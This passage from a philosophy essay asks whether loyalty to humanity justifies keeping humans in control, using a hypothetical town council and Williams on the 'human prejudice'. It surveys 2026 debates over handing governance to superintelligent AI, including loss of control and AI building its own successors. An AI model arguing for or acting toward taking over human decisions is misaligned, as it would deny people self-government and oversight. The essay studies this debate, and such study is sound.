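The three accounts also fail to distinguish Ruth from Colin in the way the selective debunking claim needs. If reasons for partiality come from people's projects, Colin may have some too, because seeing humanity honoured could be the great project of his life. If they come from relationships, he has the same reasons as Ruth, because he has lived in the same town for as long. If they come from the individuals themselves, they apply equally to him, because he and Ruth have the same neighbours. None of these accounts bases reasons for partiality on the security of an attachment.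 Colin differs from Ruth in wanting people to admire the group, and the reasons he shares with her do little to show that admiration requires human control of the budget.

Partiality toward humans need not extend to everything. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that close relationships generally give us reasons in all sorts of situations, while loyalty to a nation applies only in some. For example, a country might be entitled to put its own citizens first in a war, even if a bystander who could save only one of two strangers should not favour a fellow citizen. If loyalty to humanity is limited in a similar way, Ruth could favour humans on the question of who governs them without thinking that humans may keep elephants in circuses.

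### The racist's version

A racist could use much of this defence. He might be calm about his race, want no applause for it and make no claim about its place in the universe, yet still say that white people simply matter more to him. Grau reports that Savulescu accused Williams of underestimating how much favouring one's species resembles racism, and of ignoring how arbitrary species membership is. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the lecture, raises the simpler question of which group loyalties are acceptable.

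Williams thought the comparison failed. He pointed out that racists seldom relied on "he's black" as a reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these false claims helped keep the system going. People who rescue humans from fires don't feel a need to add such claims. Williams conceded that a critic might take this as a sign of how deep the human prejudice goes. His reply also does not address the calm racist, who makes no false claims about anybody.

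Williams's other answer is that animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about people of colour is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves and have a say in how everyone lives together.

That is a good answer about animals, but Ruth can't simply reuse it for AI, because a chatbot can argue with her. Williams himself said that his answer held for this planet as it then was, and that creatures who could reason with us would raise an entirely new sort of question. People disagree about whether AI systems care about reasons or only produce them. Until someone settles that, the comparison with racism is more worrying in a dispute about AI than in one about animals.

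Ruth can give a better answer by appealing to self-government. Racist governments excluded many of the people who had to live under their laws, and she objects to that kind of exclusion. But her principle isn't limited to humans. If AI systems turned out to have interests and had to live with the town's decisions, they too would have a claim to take part, though not to decide alone. Her principle therefore supports her objection to the council's plan, but it may not justify keeping humans in sole charge for ever.

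Williams also remarked that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and sympathise with it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate AI now but would be subordinate after a handover. A critically minded person might therefore distrust Ruth's loyalty now and admire it after the handover, when it would be too late to act on it.

### Telling Colin from Ruth

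Even if a debunking argument could undermine one attachment but not the other, the council would have to find out which one a particular resident had. Baba and colleagues emphasise that collective narcissism is a matter of degree, not a type of person. The two attachments also overlap, so many objectors will have some of both, and the council can't use residual scores to sort them into two groups.

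Ordinary judgement might do better. Baba and colleagues ran three experiments with 473 Poles in total, recruited in places such as railway stations and shopping centres. Each participant read a description of an anonymous Pole who was securely attached to the country, narcissistic about it or barely attached to it. Participants then imagined that most Poles were like this person and predicted what Poland would be like.

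They expected a nation of narcissists to be much more hostile toward outsiders than a nation of securely attached people, by 1.8 to 2.4 standard deviations. They expected the securely attached to be no more hostile than people who hardly cared about Poland. So people can tell the two attachments apart when a psychologist has clearly described each. The council has no such description of Colin, and he would probably describe himself as someone who stands up for the town.

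In two of the experiments, with 313 people, the researchers first measured participants' narcissism about Poland. Participants who scored higher expected less hostility from narcissists. Each extra point on the seven-point scale went with predictions that were 0.42 points lower in one experiment and 0.50 lower in the other. Higher scorers also expected narcissists to be more loyal to the country and to get on better with other Poles, but they expected more hostility from people who were barely attached to Poland.

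If people judge attachments to humanity in the same way, those whose resistance to AI comes from hurt pride will be the slowest to see anything wrong with that pride. They may be quicker to see a danger in neighbours who don't much mind whether humans stay in charge. This is an inference from research on Polish national identity, and the experiments can't show whose predictions were right because the countries in them were imaginary. People could also make the opposite error. A councillor who wants the software has a motive to attribute every objection to hurt pride.

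The council could avoid the problem by collecting objections anonymously and answering each on its merits. It would lose little, because an objector's vanity matters only when they give an opinion without supporting it.

### The arguments of November 2026

We can try the same approach on the public dispute over whether to hand decisions to superintelligent AI by sorting the reasons executives and commentators gave for their positions, without guessing at their motives.

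Amodei answered the report by Mills on the day it appeared, 25 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it complete whole tasks. Five days later, Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence. It would require a company to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

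The table sorts some of the arguments by whether they appeal to rank, recognition, agency or safety, where safety covers any claim about preventing harm. The last column shows what would happen to each argument if everyone knew that the AI was safe and benevolent.

| Argument | Reported by | What it appeals to | If the AI were known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to hand over control is irrational once AI prevents disasters better than people | Mills | Safety | It would become stronger |
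| Society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security | Castro | Agency | It would still apply |
| Humans should sometimes stay in charge even if they decide worse | Mills | Agency | It would still apply |
| God gave dominion to humanity, not to robots | Mills | Rank and agency | It would still apply |
| AI that builds its own successors could advance faster than people can control | Castro | Safety and agency | The safety part would disappear |
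| It is unclear where most people's consent to a handover would come in | Teslo | Agency | It would still apply |
| Companies should limit how far AI exceeds human ability | Constantin | Rank, as a means to safety and agency | It would become weaker |

None of the arguments in the table relies on the complaint that humanity gets too little recognition, so successfully debunking collective narcissism would not refute any of them.

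Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI's progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The limits they propose could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, even though the measure looks like a ranking of machines against people. Someone who valued human superiority for its own sake would have no reason to accept a looser limit just because machines had become safer. Constantin adds that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal doesn't specify where that threshold should be or who would enforce it.

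*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the proposal's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This warning goes beyond safety. Perfectly aligned AI would always do what people intend, so losing control of it would be a loss only to those who value control for itself, as Ruth does. The warning depends on that value but includes no argument for it.

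Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026) takes its title from Altman's words, which fit none of the four headings. They express partiality, much like Williams's claim that human beings matter more to us. As with Ruth's loyalty, love of people doesn't by itself show who should govern them. A supporter of handover could say the same words and mean that people deserve the best government available.

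How strong the case is for handing decisions to AI depends on the kind of decision. Supporters compare it to self-driving cars, where statistics can settle the matter because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and the passenger still chooses the destination. But a town's residents disagree about what its budget should achieve, such as whether a library is worth a rise in taxes, and safety statistics can't settle that. The analogy therefore supports letting AI carry out many tasks with agreed goals, but only weakly supports letting it choose the goals.

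Some supporters would reply that a good enough AI could choose the goals too. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI set its own direction and humanity's, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Appeals to safety and accountability are much weaker against that proposal, so Ruth has to argue that self-government is valuable for its own sake, with whatever support loyalty can give that argument.

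Other contributors say little about whether handover would be good. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October in a personal capacity and later published it as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share "the intuition that it is inevitable", but not that they agree it is good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls handover deeply unwanted but thinks the only stable alternative that is no worse is not to build superintelligence at all. If he is right, people who value self-government have a reason not to build it. Even if handover were inevitable and resistance pointless, they could still be right about what they would lose.

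Handover also seems to have little public support. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes it as mainstream in the effective altruism movement, which has much influence in AI safety, but extremely unpopular with the general public. Anyone who believes in self-government has to take public opinion seriously, even if it shifts in favour of handover. Suppose that Ruth's neighbours voted by a large majority to let the software set every future budget. As long as they could reverse the decision the next year, they would still be governing themselves, and Ruth would only have lost a vote. But an irreversible decision would also bind their grandchildren, who had no say in it.
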